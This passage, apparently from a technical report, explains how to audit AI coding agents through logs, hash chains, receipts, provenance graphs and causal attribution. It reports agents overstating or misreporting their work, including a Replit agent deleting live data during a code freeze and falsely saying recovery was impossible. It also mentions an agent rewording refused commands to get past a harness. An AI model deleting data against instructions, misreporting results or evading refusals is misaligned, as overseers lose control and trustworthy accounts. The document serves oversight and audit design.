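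The format's main weakness for the invoice case is that, to protect privacy, it stores a hash of the tool call's arguments, not the arguments themselves. If the company has kept the script, an auditor can confirm that it matches the hash, but otherwise the auditor knows only that the agent ran something. Sharif allows companies to keep the raw text in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier, which is essential for an agent that writes its own scripts.

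The format also has no field for an ordinary human approval. The optional `human_override` field covers cases where a person intervened in the agent's action or overrode it. In Sharif's worked example, a £500 payment, the agent itself makes the decision to "approve", with a confidence of 0.97. A company could adapt one of these fields to record the developer's approval, but another might adapt a different one, which would defeat the purpose of a common format.

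| Fact about the correction script | OpenTelemetry's model-call span | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Required when available | Required |
| Text of the tool call | Opt-in | Hash only |
| Refusal by the harness | No dedicated field | Outcome "denied", with optional reasons |
| Approval by a person | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Number of attempts | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
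| Rows changed | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

### Recording what happens inside the harness

Both formats organise their records around events such as model calls and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that many failures happen between these events, when the harness moves information from one place to another.

When a conversation grows too long, for example, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. Suppose the developer in the invoice case had written "don't contact customers" at the start, and the summary had dropped that sentence. The agent might then register the reminder job. A log of tool calls would contain the job, but it wouldn't show that the agent had ignored an instruction, or why. This kind of loss seems to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which summaries kept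 on average only 17% of users' constraints.

They identify eight such transfers. The harness brings in results from tools, assembles the text for the model, compacts it, writes to long-term memory, merges memories, carries out actions, rolls back to an earlier state, and delegates work to other agents. At each of these "audit points", it would write a record with the same six parts:

1. The type of transfer, the step, the session and the time.
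2. Who acted, on whose behalf and under which approval, with a count of how often that approval has been used.
3. The information that went in, with labels for its source and sensitivity.
4. The information that came out, labelled in the same way.
5. The checks that the harness ran, their results, and the user's instructions still in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers for saved copies of the system's state.

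The first part includes the timestamps that Kekatos and colleagues found missing, and the second includes the approvals. Shah and Kathrotia cite that study as a reason for recording both.

They tested the idea on 240 short runs, half of which had a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint or an approval reused after a rollback. Their records revealed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. OpenTelemetry-style spans revealed 23.3% and raised false alarms on 35.0% of the normal runs, mainly because the spans had no lasting record of approvals. A log of only tool calls revealed 16.7%, with no false alarms.

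The gap is so wide partly because they planted faults in the transfers that their own records cover and the other two mostly do not. The result confirms that nobody can find a fault in a log that omits the relevant step, but it does not measure how often such faults occur in real use. The records seem to add little overhead, at least for simple checks. Seven of the eight kinds of record took 12 to 22 microseconds at the median, compaction took about 82, and the average record was 524 bytes. Checking whether a summary has kept the meaning of an instruction needs another call to a model, which is much slower.

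Even with this design, the harness would have an identifier for a saved copy of the environment, not a list of the 1,200 rows. The company would still need the database to determine what had changed.

### A record of the database change

A good record for the correction script combines the harness's account with the database's. Suppose the company has its rule about changes to more than 100 invoices. The harness refuses the agent's first attempt because nobody has approved it. The developer then approves the script, but the second attempt loses its connection halfway through, and the database undoes the partial change. The third attempt succeeds. Its record might look like this:

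| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 47 in session 8C1E, written by the harness |
| Time (UTC) | Allowed 14:11:02, started 14:11:03, finished 14:11:12 |
| Agent | Billing assistant, with the versions of the model and the harness |
| Acting for | The developer, through the database account `billing_app` |
| Request | Message 1: correct the wrong invoice totals |
| Tool call | Call 31: the shell command `python fix_totals.py` |
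| Script | Hash of the file as it ran, and a link to a stored copy |
| Target | The `total` column of the live `invoices` table |
| Rule checked | Changes to more than 100 invoices need a person's approval |
| Approval | Number A-12, by the developer at 14:09:40, for this script's hash and up to 1,200 rows |
| Use of approval | Good for one completed change; two runs started, one completed |
| Earlier attempts | Record 41: refused before execution, no approval. Record 45: connection lost, database confirmed no rows changed |
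| Reported result | Exit code 0, output "done" |
| Confirmed effect | 1,200 rows updated in database transaction 90417; old and new values in the database log |
| Other effects | `report.csv` created, with its hash |
| Not recorded | Any network connections other than the one to the database |

The harness would write this entry in two steps, one before the script runs and one after. If it wrote only at the end, a crash could leave 1,200 changed rows and no record of the attempt.

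The refusal has its own record, even though nothing changed. Without it, an auditor would not know that the agent first tried to change the invoices without approval. A single refusal is probably harmless, but an agent that keeps rewording a refused command until one version gets through is a serious problem, and an auditor could detect it only from the records of refused calls.

Retries are risky when nobody knows whether the previous attempt worked. If the script added a missing fee to each total, running it twice would add the fee twice. The record of the failed attempt must include the database's confirmation that no rows changed, because a lost connection alone doesn't establish that. The third attempt also has its own record, linked to the other two, because the failures would be hidden if the harness overwrote a single entry each time.

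The approval identifies the script by its hash because the developer approved particular code. If the agent edited the file afterwards, the command `python fix_totals.py` would stay the same, but the hash would change and the approval would no longer apply. The count of uses guards against unintended repeats. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which an agent that retried or resumed after a crash could carry out one approved action several times, and the remedy was to keep the count in permanent storage outside the conversation.

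"Reported result" and "confirmed effect" are separate fields because they come from different sources. Here, the reported result is the script's output, "done", and the confirmed effect is the database's count of 1,200 rows. If the two disagree, the database is the better evidence of what changed.

The nightly job needs its own record, with some different fields. Registering the job changes no invoices, so the rule about 100 invoices would not apply and the harness might not request approval. The record should contain the job's name, its schedule, the hash of its script and the account it will run under. It should also state what the job can do, including emailing customers. The harness could get most of this from the tool call, but it would have to read the script to detect that the job can email customers.

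## Whether the record can be trusted

The record of the correction script is useful only if its entries were true when the harness wrote them and nobody has changed them since. The agent's closing message to the developer left out the nightly job, so starting with the agent's own account of its work could mislead an investigator looking into the reminder emails.

The harness's log is a better source, because ordinary software wrote it as events happened. It contains the call that registered the job. But the company controls the log, and if a customer sued over the reminders, the company could delete that entry before handing the log over. To rely on the log as evidence, the customer needs a way to check it that does not depend on the company's honesty.

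Logs and self-reports are easy to confuse because a harness usually stores the model's messages alongside its tool calls. The message "all tests pass" in a log is good evidence that the model wrote those words, but not that the tests passed.

### When an agent's report is wrong

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. It then wrote that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, and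 it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as something a rollback reverses, although it described this for the development environment.

Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored instructions, and this confession is also a self-report. Replit could check the commands against its logs, but it could not confirm the panic that way, because the model generated that explanation only after Lemkin questioned it.

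*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which even a log of the agent's commands might not have exposed the error. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup and reported that the password was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, and the agent's owner could see it through the provider's website. A log of Ash's commands would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the local reset had succeeded.

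These could be rare accidents, but studies of larger samples suggest otherwise. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. The agents had often done real work and then claimed more than it established, as in these examples:

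| What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| A fix was "deployed and healthy" | The health check had passed for an older version, and the new one had not started |
| "Done", after 225 tests passed | The agent had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| A fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, which proposes changes to a project) | The project had accepted the pull request over an hour before the agent made the fix |
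| "All clean", after a code check | The agent had filtered the output down to a line that showed only that the check had run |
| The to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 | It had 10 |

The 37% figure includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies could differ.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which agents built on twelve models each reviewed a set of files small enough for every model to process at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though retrieving a single line unique to a file counted as reading it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely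 claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Reports may be even less reliable when other systems share the work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of 5,851 developer sessions, found that agents' reports include only a small share of what the agents did. When an agent departs from its original plan, its report also tends to describe the work as closer to that plan than it was. The missing nightly job in the invoice case would therefore be fairly typical.

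An investigator can determine from a harness log whether an agent opened a file, because opening a file requires a tool call. The log is often not enough to determine whether a fix is live or an email is gone, so the investigator also has to check the system that was supposed to change.

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim in a report identify the version it concerns, the record that supports it and anything still unchecked. In the invoice case, a better closing message would cite database transaction 90417 for the 1,200 rows, and add that the nightly job exists, has not yet run and can email customers. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares reports with earlier records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But such a detector needs those earlier records to be accurate.

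### Making changes to a log detectable

The simplest protection for a log is append-only storage, which lets a program add entries but not edit or delete them. The log also has to be kept where the agent can't change it, because a coding agent that runs under the developer's account could otherwise overwrite the file with an ordinary shell command. Even then, an administrator who controls the storage can usually turn off the append-only restriction.

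A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each new record, the logging program computes a hash from the record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the i-th record, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one.

For example, suppose each record contains one number, h_0 is 0, and H is a toy hash function that gives the last three digits of record_i + 2 × h_(i-1). The company's log has three records. Later, someone edits the second from 1,200 rows to 12 so that the logged change looks too small to need approval.

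| Record | Original calculation | Stored hash | Correct hash after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer approves up to 1,200 rows | 1,200 + 2 × 0 = 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2. Script changes 1,200 rows (altered to 12) | 1,200 + 2 × 200 = 1,600 | 600 | 412 |
| 3. Agent registers 1 nightly job | 1 + 2 × 600 = 1,201 | 201 | 825 |

If the person changes only the record, an auditor who recomputes its hash will get 412, but the log has 600. If the person also replaces the stored 600 with 412, record 3 will no longer match, because its hash should now be 825 but is still 201. To make the log consistent again, the person has to recompute every hash from the altered record to the end.

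The toy function is too weak for real use because changing record 2 to 2,200 rows would leave its hash at 600, so checking the hash wouldn't reveal the change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal digits. There is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Sharif's log format, described in the previous section, uses a slight variation. Each record contains a hash of the entire previous record, including the hash stored in it. The program converts each record to a standard form before hashing so that a stray space doesn't change the hash. The newest record is unprotected until another follows it. Someone could also delete records from the end and leave a valid chain. Sharif's sessions end with a closing record, so an auditor could notice if it was missing, but a crash could also prevent it from being written.

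Anyone who can edit the whole log can also recompute its hash chain, since the hash function is public. Digital signatures make such tampering harder to hide. The logging program signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who gets into the storage cannot produce valid signatures without the private key.

In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and use the agent's private key. If the agent's shell commands can read that key, a script could sign false records, so a separate logging program should hold it. The company would still control that program and could alter a record, rebuild the chain and sign everything again.

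To guard against this, the company can send hashes to an outside party as it adds records. In the example, it would need to send only the last hash, 201, because it depends on all three records. If the company later produced a log that ended in 825, the outside party could compare the two hashes and see that the log had changed. It would not need to see the records, which may contain customers' details.

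A transparency log is a service that adds each signed statement to an append-only register and returns a receipt. The company cannot later deny that the statement existed, and the service cannot show different histories to different auditors without risking detection. The IETF published a general design for such services in June 2026, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026).

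### What an intact chain does not prove

A company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last sent out a hash. The invoice session lasted only twenty minutes, so a company that sends a hash every midnight could rebuild the session's entire log that afternoon. The rebuilt chain would pass every check, and the outside party would receive only the new version. Sending a hash after each important action would leave much less time for rewriting, but it would create more traffic.

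A chain also preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. Suppose that nobody approved the correction script, but the company's software wrote an approval into the log at 14:09:40, before the script ran. The entry would have a plausible time, a valid signature and an outside receipt issued promptly. The chain would equally preserve an honest mistake, such as the harness copying the script's "done" into the field for the confirmed effect.

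A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the harness never logged the call that registered the nightly job, the chain would have no broken link. Numbering the records reveals a missing record only if someone removed it after it was numbered. The chain protects the log's integrity (its records have not changed) but does not establish its completeness (every relevant event has a record). Nian and colleagues assess the two separately for this reason.

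### Receipts from the receiving service

Checking whether a log is complete requires records from another party involved in the same events. In the invoice case, the messaging service has its own record of the message to finance, and the firm that delivers the company's email has a record of the 300 reminders. If either recorded a message that is missing from the company's log, the log is incomplete.

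The auditor should get these records directly from the services. A company that wants to hide an action can leave out both its own log entry and the receipt, so receipts the company selects are weak evidence that its log is complete.

A useful receipt would contain a hash of the request, the time, the account that sent it and the result, all signed by the service. It could expose false entries in the record as well as missing ones. In Ash's case, a record from the email provider would have shown no deletion. The pull request showed that nothing had arrived from the agent that reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository.

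But a receipt covers only what the service could observe, so the email firm could not confirm that an agent had set up the job. A receipt showing that the firm accepted a message also doesn't prove that the message was delivered. No outside party can confirm the 1,200 database rows, because the company runs both the harness and the database. Comparing the two systems' logs can catch ordinary mistakes, but it offers little protection against a company willing to alter both.

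### Linking records across organisations

Receipts are hard to use if each organisation identifies the same piece of work differently. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes linking receipts through the "audit context" mentioned in the previous section. The first version was posted with the IETF in May 2026 and a revision in September. Like Sharif's format, the proposal is a draft and not a standard.

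In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, and wants to know which of the three agents made the mistake. The architecture has four types of record, which might look like this for the flight:

| Record | What it contains | Possible entry |
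|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The user's requests, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | The user's agent asks the agency's agent for an economy ticket |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user approves a higher price |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The airline issues a business-class ticket |

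Each participant records its own part, and every request carries an audit context with an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, and the identities of the party acting and the party it acts for. An auditor could use these records to follow a flight booking from one organisation to the next. If the travel agency received a request for an economy ticket but its request to the airline did not mention economy, the agency's agent probably caused the error.

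Kühlewind and Birkholz do not treat the agent as a trusted source, because its records of itself may be useful for monitoring but cannot give an outsider proof that is hard to deny. They have services record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent", and they keep the store of records separate from the agent. A transparency log can establish that a record existed at a given time. To show what software produced the record, they use attestation, in which a machine supplies signed evidence of what it was running.

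The September revision also lets each agent have its own store and copy its records to the store of the agent it deals with. This would be easier to set up, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it requires more trust in the agents' operators. They also list problems that the architecture cannot solve, including a service that refuses to record what happened and operators who collude across all the roles.

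Adoption would require work from nearly everyone involved. The application where the user types the request would have to record it in a form others can verify. The companies that run agents would have to pass the audit context on, and the services those agents call would have to accept it and keep matching records. Someone independent would have to run the stores and transparency logs. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for a meeting to form an IETF working group, also lists a new data format for the records and extensions to existing web protocols. The IETF declined the meeting request in July 2026.

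Many services also lack the technical basis for it. On an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a product for delegating credentials, described agents that shop for people across many retail sites. Some of these sites recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, so the retailer may have no sign that an agent is placing the order. Kühlewind (2026) replied that the architecture should also work with other methods of granting access, but that combining chains of delegation across them was outside the proposed work.

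Some companies also have more reason than others to keep these records. Companies that run agents may want them to reassure customers. A service that only receives an agent's requests would pay to store records that mostly help settle other people's disputes and might occasionally prove the service wrong. Payment firms seem likely to join first because they already have to keep records of who authorised a transaction. A small online shop has little reason to join unless a law or a large customer requires it.

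The company in the invoice case could link its own records without waiting for anyone else. To get outside evidence about the reminders, it would need the email firm to accept and store the session's identifier with each message. The company's mail system could take that identifier from the job's definition and add it to every message, so that including it wouldn't depend on the script the agent wrote.

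## Tracing an effect back to its cause

Even a complete, unaltered log only lists events in the order they happened. In the invoice case, the agent might write `fix_totals.py`, then read three other files, edit `billing.py` and install a package before running the script. The order of these events doesn't establish whether the script needed the package, or whether anything in the three files affected the new totals. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that an agent may reuse a file it made many steps earlier, and that two neighbouring tool calls may be unrelated.

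A manager who wants to know where `report.csv` came from needs to know how events are connected. To explain why 300 customers got a reminder, the manager also needs to know which of those connections affected the outcome.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records the connections explicitly. The usual vocabulary comes from PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It has three kinds of node:

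- An entity is a thing, such as a file, a message or a database row.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as one run of a script.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. The developer, the company and the coding agent are all agents in this sense.

Arrows between the nodes record, for example, that an activity used an entity or generated one, or that one agent acted on behalf of another. They point backwards, from a product to its sources, so an investigator can start at `report.csv` and follow them to the developer's request:

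1. One run of `fix_totals.py` generated `report.csv`.
2. That run used the script and the invoice rows as they stood before the correction.
3. The file-editing tool generated the script, using the text of a tool call.
4. A response from the model generated that text. The response used the conversation up to that point, which included the contents of `billing.py` and the developer's request.
5. The developer wrote the request.

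Further arrows connect the run to the coding agent, the coding agent to the developer and the developer to the company. The run in step 1 generated both the report and the 1,200 corrected rows, so the rows also lead back to that run. The message to the finance team is on a different branch, so someone who starts from the report never reaches it.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the chain. The harness sends the model the whole conversation, so the response "used" all of it, including files that made no difference to the script. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, therefore grades arrows by how they were produced. A harness can log that a step used or generated something, but whether the result depended on it must always be inferred by working out what would have happened otherwise. An agent's own statement about its sources is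 weaker evidence still. The survey also does not draw an arrow just because one step followed another.

Influencing a decision is also different from justifying it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it.

### Comparing files before and after a run

A harness that logs a command doesn't necessarily log the files that the command generated. Cursor's before-and-after comparison can find them. The harness only needs to list every file in the project folder with its hash before the command runs and again afterwards, without keeping full copies. A file that appears only in the later list is new, and one whose hash has changed has been edited. This would find `report.csv`. If the harness compares the files before and after each command, not just the whole session, it can also separate the script's changes from the package installer's.

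Like the session test, the comparison would count a colleague's edit made while the script was running. Giving the agent its own copy of the repository avoids most of these errors. If that is impractical, an operating system trace can show which process wrote each file.

Comparing snapshots of one machine doesn't show changes on other machines. The company has the database's log for the 1,200 rows, but it can't take a snapshot of the messaging service before and after the message to finance.

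Delayed effects are the most serious gap, because they don't exist when the harness makes its second list. A comparison at the end of the session would find the nightly job's script, and perhaps the scheduler's entry, but not the emails. A comparison two weeks later would also include everything the company's staff had changed in that time. If the job's definition contains the session's identifier, each night's run can be recorded as a new activity in the graph, with an arrow back to the call that registered the job.

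### Rebuilding the connections from a log

Most existing logs contain no such arrows, and several research groups have tried to add them afterwards. AgentTrails, a prototype by Wu and colleagues, treats each tool call as an activity and its inputs and outputs as entities. It draws an exact arrow when the arguments of a later call contain a filename, path or other identifier from an earlier response. Looser matches, such as a shared value or column name, are candidates for a language model to review. The software rejects any change that would put an effect before its cause. Users can distinguish the exact arrows from the model's additions.

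Exact matching would probably fail for the correction script. The script printed only "done", so no response contains the name `report.csv`, and AgentTrails would have no identifier to match if the agent opened the report later. A before-and-after comparison would supply the missing name.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on a physics calculation and a set of genetics runs. In the physics run, the graph showed that several constants fed into one intermediate quantity, which the agent then used in two other calculations. To measure accuracy, the group has marked 234 correct arrows by hand in ten logs. They call the early results promising but give no figures, so it is not yet known how often AgentTrails misses an arrow or adds a false one.

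*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that lets a reviewer start from a claim in an agent's closing message and work back to the files and tests behind it. The system runs beside a Codex session and copies its transcript. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work and draws arrows with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

In one of LEDGER's two case studies, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and tested again. The finished code contains a single function, but LEDGER's graph records the two stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which part.

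The copied transcript is reliable, but the structure above it is a model's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues warn can be incomplete or wrong. They leave testing whether the same session produces the same graph twice to later work. Two case studies also can't establish whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph than with the plain transcript.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks or datasets, and found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance. They searched by following citations from 15 starting works, so the search was not exhaustive.

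### But-for causes and actual causes

A provenance graph narrows the search for a cause, but many things on the path to an effect make no difference to it. The simplest test of whether something made a difference is the but-for test, a general form of the dependence test. Under this test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C.

Suppose three things went wrong in the invoice case. The developer's request ended with a careless instruction to "keep customers informed". The repository contained an old billing guide that told staff to schedule a reminder for every corrected invoice, a policy the finance department had since dropped. The agent registered the job without asking anyone. The variables I, D and C stand for the instruction, the document and the agent's choice, and each is 1 if that factor was present and 0 if not. E stands for the emails.

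If the agent would have set up reminders only because the instruction and the guide pointed the same way, then

E = I ∧ D ∧ C

where ∧ means "and". Removing any one of the three prevents the emails, so all three pass the but-for test. The customers' failure to pay passes too, so the test doesn't pick out what went wrong.

The test has a worse problem when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose that either the instruction or the guide would have been enough by itself:

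E = C ∧ (I ∨ D)

where ∨ means "or". Without the instruction, the agent would still have followed the guide. Without the guide, it would still have followed the instruction. Neither passes the but-for test, although there would have been no emails if both had been absent. Only the agent's choice passes, so an investigator who relied on this test would overlook both the developer's careless wording and the finance department's outdated guide.

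Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles such cases better. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. In the simplified form that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, W, such that changing X while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome. W can be empty.
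3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets condition 2.

When W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. Holding some facts fixed matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose the company already had a reminder program that ran at 6 a.m. and emailed anyone who had not yet received a reminder. The agent's job ran at midnight, so the older program sent nothing. Under the but-for test, the agent's job was not a cause, because without it the older program would have sent the emails a few hours later. It was a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because if we hold fixed that the older program sent nothing, removing the agent's job leaves no emails.

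For the two sufficient causes, X can be a pair of variables. Changing I alone achieves nothing while D keeps its actual value, and changing D alone achieves nothing while I keeps its own. Changing both prevents the emails. The instruction and the guide are therefore a joint cause, and each is part of it. (Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version allows W to take values it did not really have, and so counts each as a cause by itself.)

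| Factor | But-for test, both needed | But-for test, either enough | Halpern's 2015 definition, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless instruction | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Outdated guide | Cause | Not a cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Agent's choice not to ask | Cause | Cause | Cause |

To measure how much each factor contributed, an investigator can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses to divide credit among steps that interact. The investigator adds the three factors behind the emails one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and credits whichever one triggers the emails. The shares depend on which equation is true. If either the instruction or the guide is enough, the agent's choice gets the credit in four of the six orders, and the instruction and the guide get it in one each. If both are needed,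 each of the three factors gets a third of the credit.

### Finding out what the agent would have done

The right equation isn't in any log, because it depends on what the agent would have done if it had never read the guide. To estimate that, the company would have to restore the files, the database and the conversation to the moment before the agent registered the job, remove the guide, and let the agent continue in a sandbox that can't email anyone. A single re-run would be weak evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent registered the job in 18 of 20 runs with the guide and in 3 of 20 without it, the company would have good evidence that the guide made the agent more likely to register the job.

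Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about which part of an agent's history caused a failure needs evidence from rerunning the agent with that history changed, or from an estimation method that has been checked against such reruns. They describe four useful changes: repairing an error, presenting the same text as coming from a different source, replacing text with harmless filler of the same length, and inserting an error. The change must fit the question. For example, if an agent's mistake has already altered a database, deleting the mistake from the conversation shows only how reading about it affected the agent. Measuring the mistake's full effect requires going back to before it happened.

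A restored state can be incomplete even when its hash matches that of the saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program choosing the actions. The restored copies had the same hash as the saved state and agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they diverged from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position of the random number generator, and saving that as well removed every difference.

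The experiment shows that comparing restored copies with one another is a poor check, since they can all contain the same error. It doesn't show that such errors would mislead an investigation, because none of these divergences changed the final grade and the experiment used no language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited re-run with the original and publishing how often the two agree. *Causal Agent Replay* doesn't report such a comparison, and its tests used only two artificial causal models.

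### Asking a model to find the mistake

Because re-running takes a lot of resources, many researchers have tried asking a language model to find the mistake by reading the log. This work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 184 annotated runs, some from teams designed by an algorithm and others from teams designed by people. For each run, the model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

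The study tried three ways of reading the log. The model could read everything at once, go through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, reproduce these results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Method | Exact step, algorithm-designed teams | Exact step, human-designed teams |
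|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Everything at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the algorithm-designed teams, random guessing did better than all three methods. Naming the agent was easier, and reading everything at once identified the correct one in just over half of the runs.

Newer models and methods do much better. Deng and colleagues' system first builds a graph of which steps used information from which others, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through it. With GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, it identified the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs and the right agent in 72.3%. When the same model read the whole log at once, it found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs, but came within three steps of it in 68.5%. Reading the log is often enough to get close to the right step, and the graph helps to find it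 exactly.

Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the point where each failure began is known. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on 300 of its text runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *CatchBench* (2026), another test of finding the decisive step, GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, still missed about half.

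These scores also depend on labels that can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96% of the time on the data they tested. They then used replay to look for a step in each of 596 failed runs after which the run could no longer succeed, and only 66 runs had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the usual label for the decisive step was the point where it gave up.

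A label that names an agent can't describe a fault in the harness. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 45% of the failed runs from human-designed teams in Who&When ended when a model provider's content filter caused a crash. In those runs, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a proposed correction works. Its agents handle refunds, stock and customer emails for a simulated online shop. A model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It also runs a placebo that keeps the agent's original action, and subtracts the placebo's success rate from the replacement's. The placebo matters because replaying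 an agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. In one task, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43, and at least four of the five continuations then succeeded. Two others proposed looking up an order at step 34, and three of the five then succeeded. With a benchmark that accepted only one decisive step, one of these useful diagnoses would have counted as wrong. Canale and Soulis accept that an effective correction need not address the earliest cause. In the invoice case, deleting the nightly job before it sent its first emails would have prevented them, but the mistake occurred two weeks earlier.

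### Tracing one action to its sources

An auditor may also need to explain an action that didn't lead to failure, and one action can raise several questions. An auditor looking at the call that registered the nightly job might ask why the job emails customers, which could trace back to the developer's instruction, and why it waits 14 days, which could trace back to the billing guide. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark from August, gives each action one main source, which would force a choice between the instruction and the guide.

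Liu and colleagues published a benchmark in September that makes the question part of the task. A model receives the history of a run, one action and a question in ordinary words. It has to find the step where the answer first appears and the later steps that carry it forward to the action. The benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four kinds:

- which policy an action was based on
- where a value in a tool call came from
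- how a failure spread
- what led to unsafe behaviour

The runs come from two existing collections of simulated tasks. A language model drafted the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the sources in a sample they both examined.

The group's own method uses three small open models, none of which needs access to the model that ran the agent. Each compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as the 14-day delay, and calculates which parts of the history its preference between the two is most sensitive to. If the three disagree on the most likely source, another model chooses among their top candidates. On 1,041 questions that the group had not used for tuning, the results were:

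| Method | Correct source | All intermediate steps exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models combined | 64.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.5% | 21.4% |

The large models in this comparison were well behind the best available by September 2026, so the small models' lead may not last. Even the best method identifies the wrong source about one time in three, so it would be safer for an auditor to treat its answer as a suggestion and check the step it points to.

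### Why influence is not fault

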